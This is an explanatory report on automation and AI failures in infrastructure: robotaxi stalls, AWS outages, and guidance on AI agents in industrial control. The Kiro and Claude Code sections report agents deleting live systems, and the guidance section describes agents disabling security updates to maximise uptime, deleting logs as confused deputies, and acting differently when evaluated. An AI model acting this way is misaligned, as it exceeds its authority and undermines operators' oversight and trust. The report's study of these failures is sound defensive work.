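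San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also wanted data on where stoppages happen and how long they last, which Waymo still treats as confidential. Without it, the city can't tell whether the 96% of stops that ended by themselves lasted three minutes or 50, or whether they were outside fire stations. A proposed CPUC decision from September (Baker (2026), in *Track 1A Decision*) covers permits, exemptions and airports, but has no section on emergency planning.

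The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went further in its April 2026 rules, which partly carry out a 2024 law and so are not simply a reaction to the blackout. The rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). The DMV can now also limit the size of a fleet, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit.

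California's April 2026 rules would have addressed the hotline's failure more directly than the original queue of vehicle requests, because their 30-second limit applies only to calls from first responders. The rules set licence and training requirements for remote assistants, but California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) mentions no minimum number of staff per vehicle. An order to leave a zone also does little to move a car that is waiting for permission to cross the next junction.

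The new reporting rule has a similar gap. Companies must report each "immobilization", including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Under that definition, Waymo would have had to report about 4% of its 1,593 stops. The rest ended after a wait, so a car could block a fire engine for 20 minutes without the company having to report it.

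### Other fleets that stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, in central China. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries (The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some passengers were stuck for hours, and online videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped taxis from behind (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). China then suspended new permits for driverless vehicles and ordered local safety reviews (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026).

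The police did not say in their statement which system had failed. A faulty update, a lost connection or a crashed server could each stop a whole fleet, and each needs a different remedy. Unlike in San Francisco, there was no report of an outside cause such as a power cut, so the fault was probably in the service itself.

Waymo's fleet has had trouble in San Francisco twice since the blackout, for other reasons. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio park (The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some ran out of charge and blocked the road, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams on 18 November because they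 couldn't get through flooded streets.

| Event | What stopped the cars | Reported scale | Would more remote staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Waiting for confirmation | 1,593 stops, not all for this reason | Yes, for cars with a connection |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Unspecified "system failure" | At least 100 cars | Unknown |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Gridlock and empty batteries | Dozens of cars | Hardly |
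| San Francisco, November 2026 | Flooded streets | Several cars | Probably not much |

Waymo handled the flood better than the blackout in one respect. It tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11:00, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This left fewer cars on the road that could get stuck. Operators can take this precaution before a forecast storm, but not before a substation fire or an earthquake.

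Three days after the flood, Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* a recall to correct how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. A car may therefore have to understand an officer's gestures as well as recognise that the traffic lights are out. If a fleet can't do this, its cars will send requests for help to the same remote staff.

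## Cloud outages involving automation and AI agents

Conventional automation caused a major outage in October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider of cloud computing (computers, storage and software rented over the internet). A backlog of requests, like the one that left Waymo's cars waiting, prolonged the outage. No AI agent was involved. A much smaller AWS interruption two months later did involve an agent, Amazon's coding tool Kiro, but Amazon blames an engineer's permissions, not the AI.

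### The empty address record

The October outage began in Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to keep track of their work. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical address of a machine.

DynamoDB runs on so many machines that AWS updates these addresses automatically. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic for each name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one group fails.

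Shortly before midnight on 19 October, two of the copies, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main Virginia address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
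4. Enactor B ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted A's plan, although that plan was now in use.
5. The address record was now empty. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, an error that occurs only when events happen in a particular order. It can stay hidden for years because that order is unlikely.

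All three copies had this flaw, so having spares gave no protection, and the flaw could cause harm only when there were at least two copies. Adding more copies could have made the failure more likely, because three copies form three pairs that could interfere with each other, while six form 15. A better protection would be a rule against deleting a plan in use, or a verifier that blocks the publication of an empty record. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans.

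### Why other services failed in turn

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's main Virginia address stops working |
| 00:38 | Engineers trace the problem to DNS |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the addresses |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the programs that manage servers |
| 05:28 | Customers can start some new servers again |
| 06:21 | Network settings are slow to reach the new servers |
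| 09:36 | Engineers turn off a safeguard that is removing healthy equipment |
| 10:36 | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 13:50 | The server rental service is back to normal |
| 14:20 | The main outage ends |

The address fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, caused most of the rest. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

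When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that renewal attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue, so the software made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited new work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied the queues.

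Another backlog then formed in the software that sends network settings to new servers, so customers could start servers, but some had no working connection. Automatic health checks tested these servers too early, recorded them as broken, removed them from service and then put them back when a later check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered another safeguard that took working equipment out of service. Spain's protective relays similarly made the grid's problems worse in April 2025 by disconnecting power plants.

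Another safeguard failed because it covered missing responses but not wrong ones. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass its account-checking system if that system didn't respond. Instead, the system gave wrong answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. The grid agents that failed on false data had a similar weakness, since plausible but incorrect data are much harder to detect than missing data.

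### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a simple example in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. A server can handle an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients that get no answer within nine seconds resend the request, up to three times.

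The researchers raised the arrival rate to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to 9.5. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would then have emptied in about 200 seconds. In the simulation, which included retries, the queue was still full ten minutes later.

This happens because a request that arrives behind 90 others waits nine seconds, so its client sends a copy before the answer comes. The server then wastes time on requests that clients have already abandoned, and the copies keep the queue full. The Waymo queue differed in that a waiting car could not send its request twice. Cutting new arrivals to 8 a second let the simulated server recover quickly.

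In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers reduced the load directly in over 55% of them.

Operators accept the risk because running close to the limit is efficient. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores copies of common answers, handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

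Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the underlying fault is that components which would each recover alone keep disturbing one another, and that overload is only a symptom. For example, a client that retries its requests and a server that works through its queue can together prevent any recovery. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore suggest that servers handle original requests before retries, which can prevent the failure without making clients wait longer between attempts.

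*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) counts 141 affected AWS services in October 2025 and lists the address fault itself as a metastable failure. The term fits the lease backlog better. The empty record persisted because the software was stuck in an inconsistent state, not because it was overloaded.

AWS promised to limit incoming work based on queue length, and to test how the lease software recovers as well as how it handles growth. The same precautions would suit systems that AI agents use, because many agents running the same model might all retry after an error.

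### The Kiro incident

Kiro can write software and act on its user's behalf. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it change a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The February 2026 article relied on four people familiar with the matter.

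Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon said that an engineer's role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, and that this could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

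The extent of the interruption is also in dispute. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports AWS as saying that it involved one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's separate mainland China system. Either way, the interruption was far smaller than the October outage.

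Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier incident affected an internal system outside AWS, but Amazon did not explain in its reply what happened.

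### User error or AI error?

The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. Both the role and Kiro's decision could have contributed, and more evidence would show how much each one mattered.

| Evidence | Would support "user error" | Would support "AI error" |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's instruction | Delete and rebuild the system | Fix a problem, by any method |
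| Approval | The engineer accepted a plan that clearly included deletion | Kiro went ahead without asking, or described the plan unclearly |
| What other engineers would have done | The same | A smaller change |
| Mistakes per change | Equal for people and agents | Higher for agents |

Amazon's public reply doesn't settle any of these points. One senior AWS employee, speaking anonymously, told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention". This suggests the instruction was broad, but it is only one person's account. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

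The distinction matters little for preventing an exact repeat, because an agent without permission to delete a live system can't delete it. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The distinction matters more for deciding how much work to give agents. Suppose an engineer with an unnecessary permission to delete makes 1,000 changes a year, and one change in 100,000 is a disastrous deletion. The engineer would cause about one disaster a century. An agent with the same permission and error rate that makes 100,000 changes a year would cause about one a year. So even if Amazon is right that any tool could cause the same problem, agents could make it far more frequent. If agents also make more mistakes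 per change, the risk is higher still.

Peer review would not keep up with 100,000 changes a year. An Amazon engineer said people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). It would be more practical to give the agent its own role, with permission to edit but not delete, and to save human review for the few changes that are hard to reverse.

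The software engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar accident with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nolan reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to mix up real resources and duplicates, and it erased a live website and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and for removing safety checks by letting it carry out the whole job. In his account, both the human setup error and the agent's excessive authority contributed to the accident.

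Narrow permissions don't help when an AI tool only gives advice. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including six hours when shoppers couldn't check out. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg also reports that an internal document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them.

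The AI tool in that incident needed no permission of its own to make changes, because the engineer already had permission. Amazon conceded that its systems had let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have. The relevant protection is a limit on how much any single change can affect, whether a person or an agent makes it.

### Reliance on a few providers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, just before the October outage, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Amazon alone had 29%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that the three companies' combined share had reached 67% by the second quarter of 2026. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Spending is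 therefore becoming more evenly split among the three companies rather than moving to other providers.

Spending is only a rough guide to the risk, because it doesn't show which services would stop if a provider failed. Moving to a large provider may well improve a single company's reliability, but it also exposes the company to common-mode failures, in which many companies in one AWS region can go down together.

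InfoQ (2025) reported that the October outage led to debate about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. Customers who already kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

Suppose a hospital's booking system runs on one provider that is down for 10 hours a year. If the hospital adds a second provider with equally long but unrelated outages, the system would be down only when both providers are, which is about 40 seconds a year on average. This assumes that the switch between them works and that they share no hidden dependency.

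Hidden dependencies are common enough to make that assumption risky. During the October outage, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region. A defect made Redshift contact a login service in Virginia, even for customers whose data and computers were elsewhere. A company can find such dependencies by deliberately disconnecting one region and seeing what stops working, but this is harder to do with a provider's internal systems.

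### When AI and infrastructure depend on each other

The Financial Times reported that the October outage took OpenAI's ChatGPT offline. An AI agent that runs in the cloud can fail in the same way even if its model is working properly. The dependence becomes circular if the companies that supply the agent's data centre with power, water and telecommunications come to rely on AI themselves.

Suppose a storm causes a regional blackout, and a data centre in the region has enough diesel to run for 24 hours. The grid company plans repairs using AI agents that run in that data centre. With the agents, it can restore power in 12 hours, well before the diesel runs out. Without them it needs 36 hours, because few of its staff still know how to plan the work by hand.

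Suppose the storm also cuts the cable between the grid company and the data centre. The company has to plan by hand, and the data centre shuts down after 24 hours with the power still off. A water utility then loses the pump-scheduling software it runs there, and a telephone company that repair crews use to communicate may lose its software too. The broken cable has extended a 12-hour blackout to at least 36 hours, and the new failures may extend it further.

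AWS had a small version of this problem in October, when the database fault also disabled some of its internal tools. Engineers had to restore those tools with a temporary fix before they could continue the recovery. Power grids handle the same problem by keeping some plants that can start without outside electricity, like the two that Portugal used after the Iberian blackout. The equivalent for AI would be repair tools that run locally on backup power, or staff who regularly practise repairs without them.

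Today, AI depends on the power supply more than the power supply depends on AI. AI can't run without power, but a day without the AI tools that most utilities have disclosed would probably cost money and slow some repairs without stopping the supply. Pendleton and colleagues expect dependence on AI to grow as it gradually replaces human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They want remedies in place before reversing course becomes too expensive.

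### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes technical failures at several large organisations between 11 and 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed first. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the US for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had problems.

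The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started to install in the summer, and said that AI and agents were not the cause. This failure therefore resembles the DynamoDB fault more than the Kiro incident.

The documented connection to AI is indirect. AI had recently helped find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did not restart properly after this patching, but the NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

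Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to study security patches, work out which flaws they repair and exploit those flaws. An operator that spends two weeks testing a patch may be open to attack during that time, but installing it everywhere at once may cause an outage. Installing the patch on a small group of machines first, and keeping a quick way to undo it, makes an outage less likely and involves a shorter delay.

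## Government guidance on AI in industrial control systems

Several of the failures so far depended on how much authority an operator had given its software. Since late 2025, governments have published advice on that decision. CISA and eight partner agencies released the most detailed advice on industrial control on 3 December 2025. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology. The agencies state that it creates no requirements and leaves existing law unchanged.

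### The four principles

The agencies want operators to understand AI, to consider whether a plant needs it, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes.

Understanding AI mostly means knowing how it fails. If a water utility starts drawing from a second river, a dosing model trained on the first may become less accurate, even with no fault in the software. The agencies call this drift. They want staff to be able to check a model's output against an independent source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong.

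The second principle is to ask whether established technology would do the job before buying something more complex. The agencies describe a hypothetical company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also limits data collection to 80% of the network's capacity and requires false alarms to be rare. Their other worked example is also about predictive maintenance, where the AI only makes recommendations. The agencies don't work through a case in which AI controls equipment, which is where operators need the most help.

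Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so the agencies also suggest terms for contracts with vendors. A vendor should disclose a product's AI features and warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should be able to turn those features off and should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

Under the third principle, senior managers commit to a set of rules, named people take responsibility for each part of the system, and auditors check it regularly. The agencies concede that international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require.

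The fourth principle starts with an inventory of every AI component and everything that relies on it. Operators should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and compare its false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a utility has 1,000 pumps, of which 10 are about to fail. A model that catches 90% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones will raise about 29 alarms, only 9 of them real. Staff who find nothing wrong after two out of three alarms may soon stop checking them carefully.

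### The main demands in practice

The table applies six of the agencies' more concrete demands to the water utility.

| Demand | How the utility could meet it |
|---|---|
| Test outside production first | Try the dosing model on a simulator, then on spare controllers, and only then at the plant |
| Send data out instead of granting access in | The plant pushes readings to a server at head office, which has no standing connection back |
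| Log AI decisions under a separate identity | Each dose change appears under the model's own name, not the name of the operator on shift |
| Set thresholds for reverting to non-AI control | If treated water gets too cloudy, a fixed dosing rule takes over |
| Limit active control without a human in the loop | The model makes small changes, and an operator approves larger ones |
| Keep language models out of safety decisions | A language model may summarise the shift log but may not decide whether water is safe to drink |

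Sending data only out of the plant protects it well, but it also means that an AI outside the plant can only give advice. An agent that sets doses or valve positions must be able to send commands, so the utility would have to run it inside the operational network, as with the small models at level 1 of the Purdue model, or open a narrow, well-guarded path back in. The requirement for one-way data therefore accounts for much of the limit on active control.

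A separate identity for an AI agent lets the operator see which changes came from the agent and give it fewer permissions than the person using it. It would not have settled whether the engineer or the tool was to blame for the Kiro incident at Amazon. But if most utilities can't reconstruct what their AI has done, requiring one is a modest demand that could make a large difference.

The agencies' firmest guidance is that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants. The *FLARE* experiment supports this, since its guard had to reject more than 15,000 unsafe proposals from small language models. The agencies mean physical safety, but safety decisions are not always easy to separate from other decisions. A chlorine dose, for example, affects both a water utility's costs and its customers' health.

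The agencies say to "limit" active control by AI, but they do not forbid it. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest that a person step in at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state. An operator could follow this guidance without having a person approve every action. The agencies give no figures for how large an unapproved change may be, so two utilities could both follow the guidance and give their agents very different amounts of freedom.

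### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can judge the AI's proposals and take over when necessary. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people could do this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly.

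People can't pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If the computer uses more data than a person can and decides faster, even an attentive operator can't check the decision in real time, only whether the result looks acceptable.

Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice and building a mental picture of a plant takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone taking over during an emergency can't do.

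She also warned that early experience with automation can be misleading. The first people to supervise an automatic plant had previously run it by hand, so they know what to do when it fails, but their successors never learned to run it by hand. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

Bainbridge was writing about conventional automation, but her argument seems at least as strong for learned models, whose reasoning is harder to inspect than a written rule. The nine agencies accept part of it, since they warn that skills fade, but they also list keeping people trained as a benefit of having a human in the loop. That benefit is doubtful, because an operator who approves 50 doses a day practices approving doses, not working one out when the screen is blank.

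### Experiments on people who check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automatic aid that was highly reliable but missed a few events. Those students noticed only 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without the aid noticed 97% of the same events.

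Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
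| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group erred in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. This suggests that, at a utility, approval by a newly trained operator may be a much weaker check than approval by someone who ran the plant for years without AI. Fewer operators will have that experience as people retire.

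There is also some evidence that skills fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain some of the decline.

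Adding a person doesn't reliably improve decisions. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. But an average is little guide to performance in rare disasters, which are the main reason for having a person approve an AI's actions at a power station.

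None of these experiments took place in a utility's control room, where operators have alarms, colleagues and physical readings to help them. A utility could test its own operators much as airports test baggage screeners, by adding images of fake weapons to real X-rays. It could mix a few deliberately bad proposals into an agent's output, block them from reaching the equipment, and count how many the operators reject. Without such a measurement, it is hard to know whether requiring human approval provides any real protection.

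### When approval is too slow

Having operators approve every decision can be impractical if there are too many, even when each one is easy. K-water's software at Hwaseong reruns its predictions every one to five minutes for eight processes. If it proposed one change per process every five minutes, operators would receive 96 proposals an hour, or one every 37.5 seconds. If one proposal in 1,000 were faulty, there would be about 840 faulty proposals a year, and operators who caught nine in ten would still approve about 84.

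Other events leave operators no time to approve an action. In the Iberian blackout, they had only seconds to react. CISA and its partners recognise that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They treat this as a reason for caution with AI that controls equipment directly, but in Spain the slow part was manual control.

The need for speed is a reason to automate, but not necessarily to use AI. The investigators in Spain recommended automatic control of reactors, which a fixed rule can provide. The nine agencies also warn that AI itself may be too slow for some industrial processes. Conventional devices are probably the best choice for the fastest actions, because they respond quickly and engineers can test their behaviour thoroughly.

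Any approval system also needs a rule for when nobody responds to a request. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited in the road for remote staff and became a hazard. In a plant, an AI agent's proposal could expire after a set time, leaving the process under the control of a tested fallback.

### Bounded autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen argue for assigning different decisions to different combinations of people and AI, which they call a hybrid governance architecture. The combination depends on how complex the task is, how much harm an error could do, how quickly someone must act and how much information the operator already has to handle. One system can use several combinations at once or switch between them. They argue against both full automation and relying on a person to override the machine.

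Under this architecture, an agent at the water utility might schedule the pumps on an ordinary night while an operator watches and can interrupt it. If a main burst, an automatic controller would stop the nearest pump within a second. The agent would then propose new valve settings to restore supply, but it would need an operator's approval because a wrong setting could draw dirty water into clean pipes. If the burst were one of thirty after an earthquake, managers would decide which districts get water first, and the agent would work within their decision.

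Sharma and Pursiainen use two international standards documents to set conditions for giving AI more autonomy. People must be able to monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time, and they must keep authority over strategic decisions and those with serious consequences. The paper mainly concerns robots and other AI with physical bodies. For example, it assigns pipe inspection to a robot with a human supervisor and requires human approval by default in hospitals. It allows robots in space, where distance delays communication, to do routine work alone.

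The main advantage of bounded autonomy is that people think through decisions before an emergency, when they have time. It also requires fewer approvals. If the agent at Hwaseong needed approval for only one change in 50, operators would see about two proposals an hour instead of 96 and could examine each one properly.

Bainbridge's objection still applies, because a supervisor who watches an agent and rarely intervenes has the job she described. Setting limits in advance is also difficult, as the building managers in Google and Trane's trials found when they had to list every condition they cared about. A person or a device must also detect when to change modes. Sharma and Pursiainen expect AI to struggle with situations unlike its training data, so letting the agent decide whether it is in such a situation would be risky. A simple trigger from a separate sensor, such as pressure below 2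 bar for 30 seconds, would be safer, though it would miss emergencies that nobody had thought of.

The paper includes no experiment, so it can't show that switching modes works under stress. Still, switching modes fits the evidence on speed and attention better than a general requirement for human approval does. In practice, the paper differs little from the nine agencies' guidance, because their wording leaves room for an agent to act alone within limits.

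### Newer guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published more restrictive advice, mainly about agents built on language models. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA and the other agencies. Their guidance is that organisations should use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems.

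Much of the advice concerns permissions. In one hypothetical scenario, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it permission to change files almost anywhere. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the company loses its record of who entered the network. Security specialists call the agent a confused deputy because it used its own permissions to delete logs that the employee couldn't have deleted directly.

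An agent can also cause harm while pursuing the goal it was given. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, an agent that a utility rewards for uninterrupted pumping could put off maintenance that requires stopping the pumps.

The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences. Their examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records, according to the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive. That rule would have covered Kiro's deletion of a live environment. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and expand an agent's autonomy only as their security improves. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main points in July and again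 in August, when it responded to an incident involving an agent.

The May document warns that agents based on language models may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. If they do, good results on test equipment, which the earlier guidance calls for, are weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in the plant, and monitoring after installation matters more.

The May guidance doesn't fit every AI agent in infrastructure. It is about language models, so it mostly doesn't cover K-water's dosing software, which uses standard machine learning. The December 2025 guidance does cover it. Setting the dose of a treatment chemical for a city is hardly a low-risk task, and it would be strange to restrict a language model that does it but not a regression model with the same authority, because a wrong dose does the same harm either way. The language model does bring extra dangers, such as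 following instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email.

### Running a utility in isolation

Governments have also started asking utilities to prepare to run without outside connections. The immediate reason is cyberattacks, including Iranian attacks on US water and energy equipment that federal agencies confirmed in April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. The advice matters for AI because many AI systems depend on the connections that a utility would cut.

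The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK and Canada, explains how operators can prepare to disconnect their vital systems. An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems it needs to deliver its service. It then lists its critical customers, such as hospitals and military sites, and sets a service target for each, for example in megawatts or millions of gallons a day. These targets resemble the minimum service targets that US presidential advisers proposed in 2024. Next, the operator maps every connection to the vital systems and builds points where staff can cut them.

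The guide includes a plan for an imaginary electricity transmission company, which disconnects in five steps as a threat grows:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the operational network.
2. Stop remote access from other computers on the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between operational and office systems.
4. Cut less important connections to other operators' networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

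An AI service in the cloud that receives data through the office network would stop getting readings at step 3. An agent on a computer inside the plant could keep working only if it didn't depend on anything outside. According to the guide, operational systems often depend on other systems for services such as shared login, time signals and the domain name system. Amazon's outage in October 2025 showed how much can stop when one of these services fails.

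CISA advises operators to plan for isolation lasting weeks to months and to practise switching to manual processes, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. A utility that can run on manual processes for a month has a fallback if its AI fails, whatever the cause.

The guide recommends regularly testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing them one at a time can miss dependencies between them. Such a test would also be a good remedy for fading skills, because operators would have to run the plant without the agent under realistic conditions, and managers would see how well they did.

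Isolation interrupts automatic communication with neighbouring utilities and the companies that schedule power, so the guide advises operators to plan with them beforehand. Spain restarted its grid with power from France and Morocco, which would have been harder if the operators had been unable to communicate. The guide also notes that complete isolation may be impossible for operators with widely scattered sites, and recommends strong encryption where they have to use public networks.

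### NIST's profile and the Carnegie agenda

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning more detailed advice. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a "profile" that will adapt NIST's general framework for managing AI risks for use in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators turn a general wish for trustworthy AI into requirements they can give to developers and suppliers.

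The note lists several requirements that are stricter in infrastructure than elsewhere, including predictable behaviour, explanations, failing safely and graceful degradation, which means losing service gradually and in a planned order. Its examples include optimisation software that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors, and an agent that responds to cyberattacks by itself within tested limits. Predictable behaviour will be hard to achieve with language models, because developers usually build some randomness into the models' answers.

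NIST hopes the profile will give operators more confidence to deploy AI agents. Less than a month later, CISA and its partners advised using agents only for low-risk tasks. The two aims are compatible if the profile eventually describes the tests an agent must pass before it gets more authority, but operators don't yet have an agreed test.

NIST does not seem to have released a public draft of the profile since then. The project's web page, NIST's *Concept Note*, shows no update after 7 April and offers a mailing list and discussion group but no draft. NIST planned to make its main announcements through the mailing list, so members may have seen more. The profile is separate from NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a draft on cybersecurity that was open for comment until 30 January 2026.

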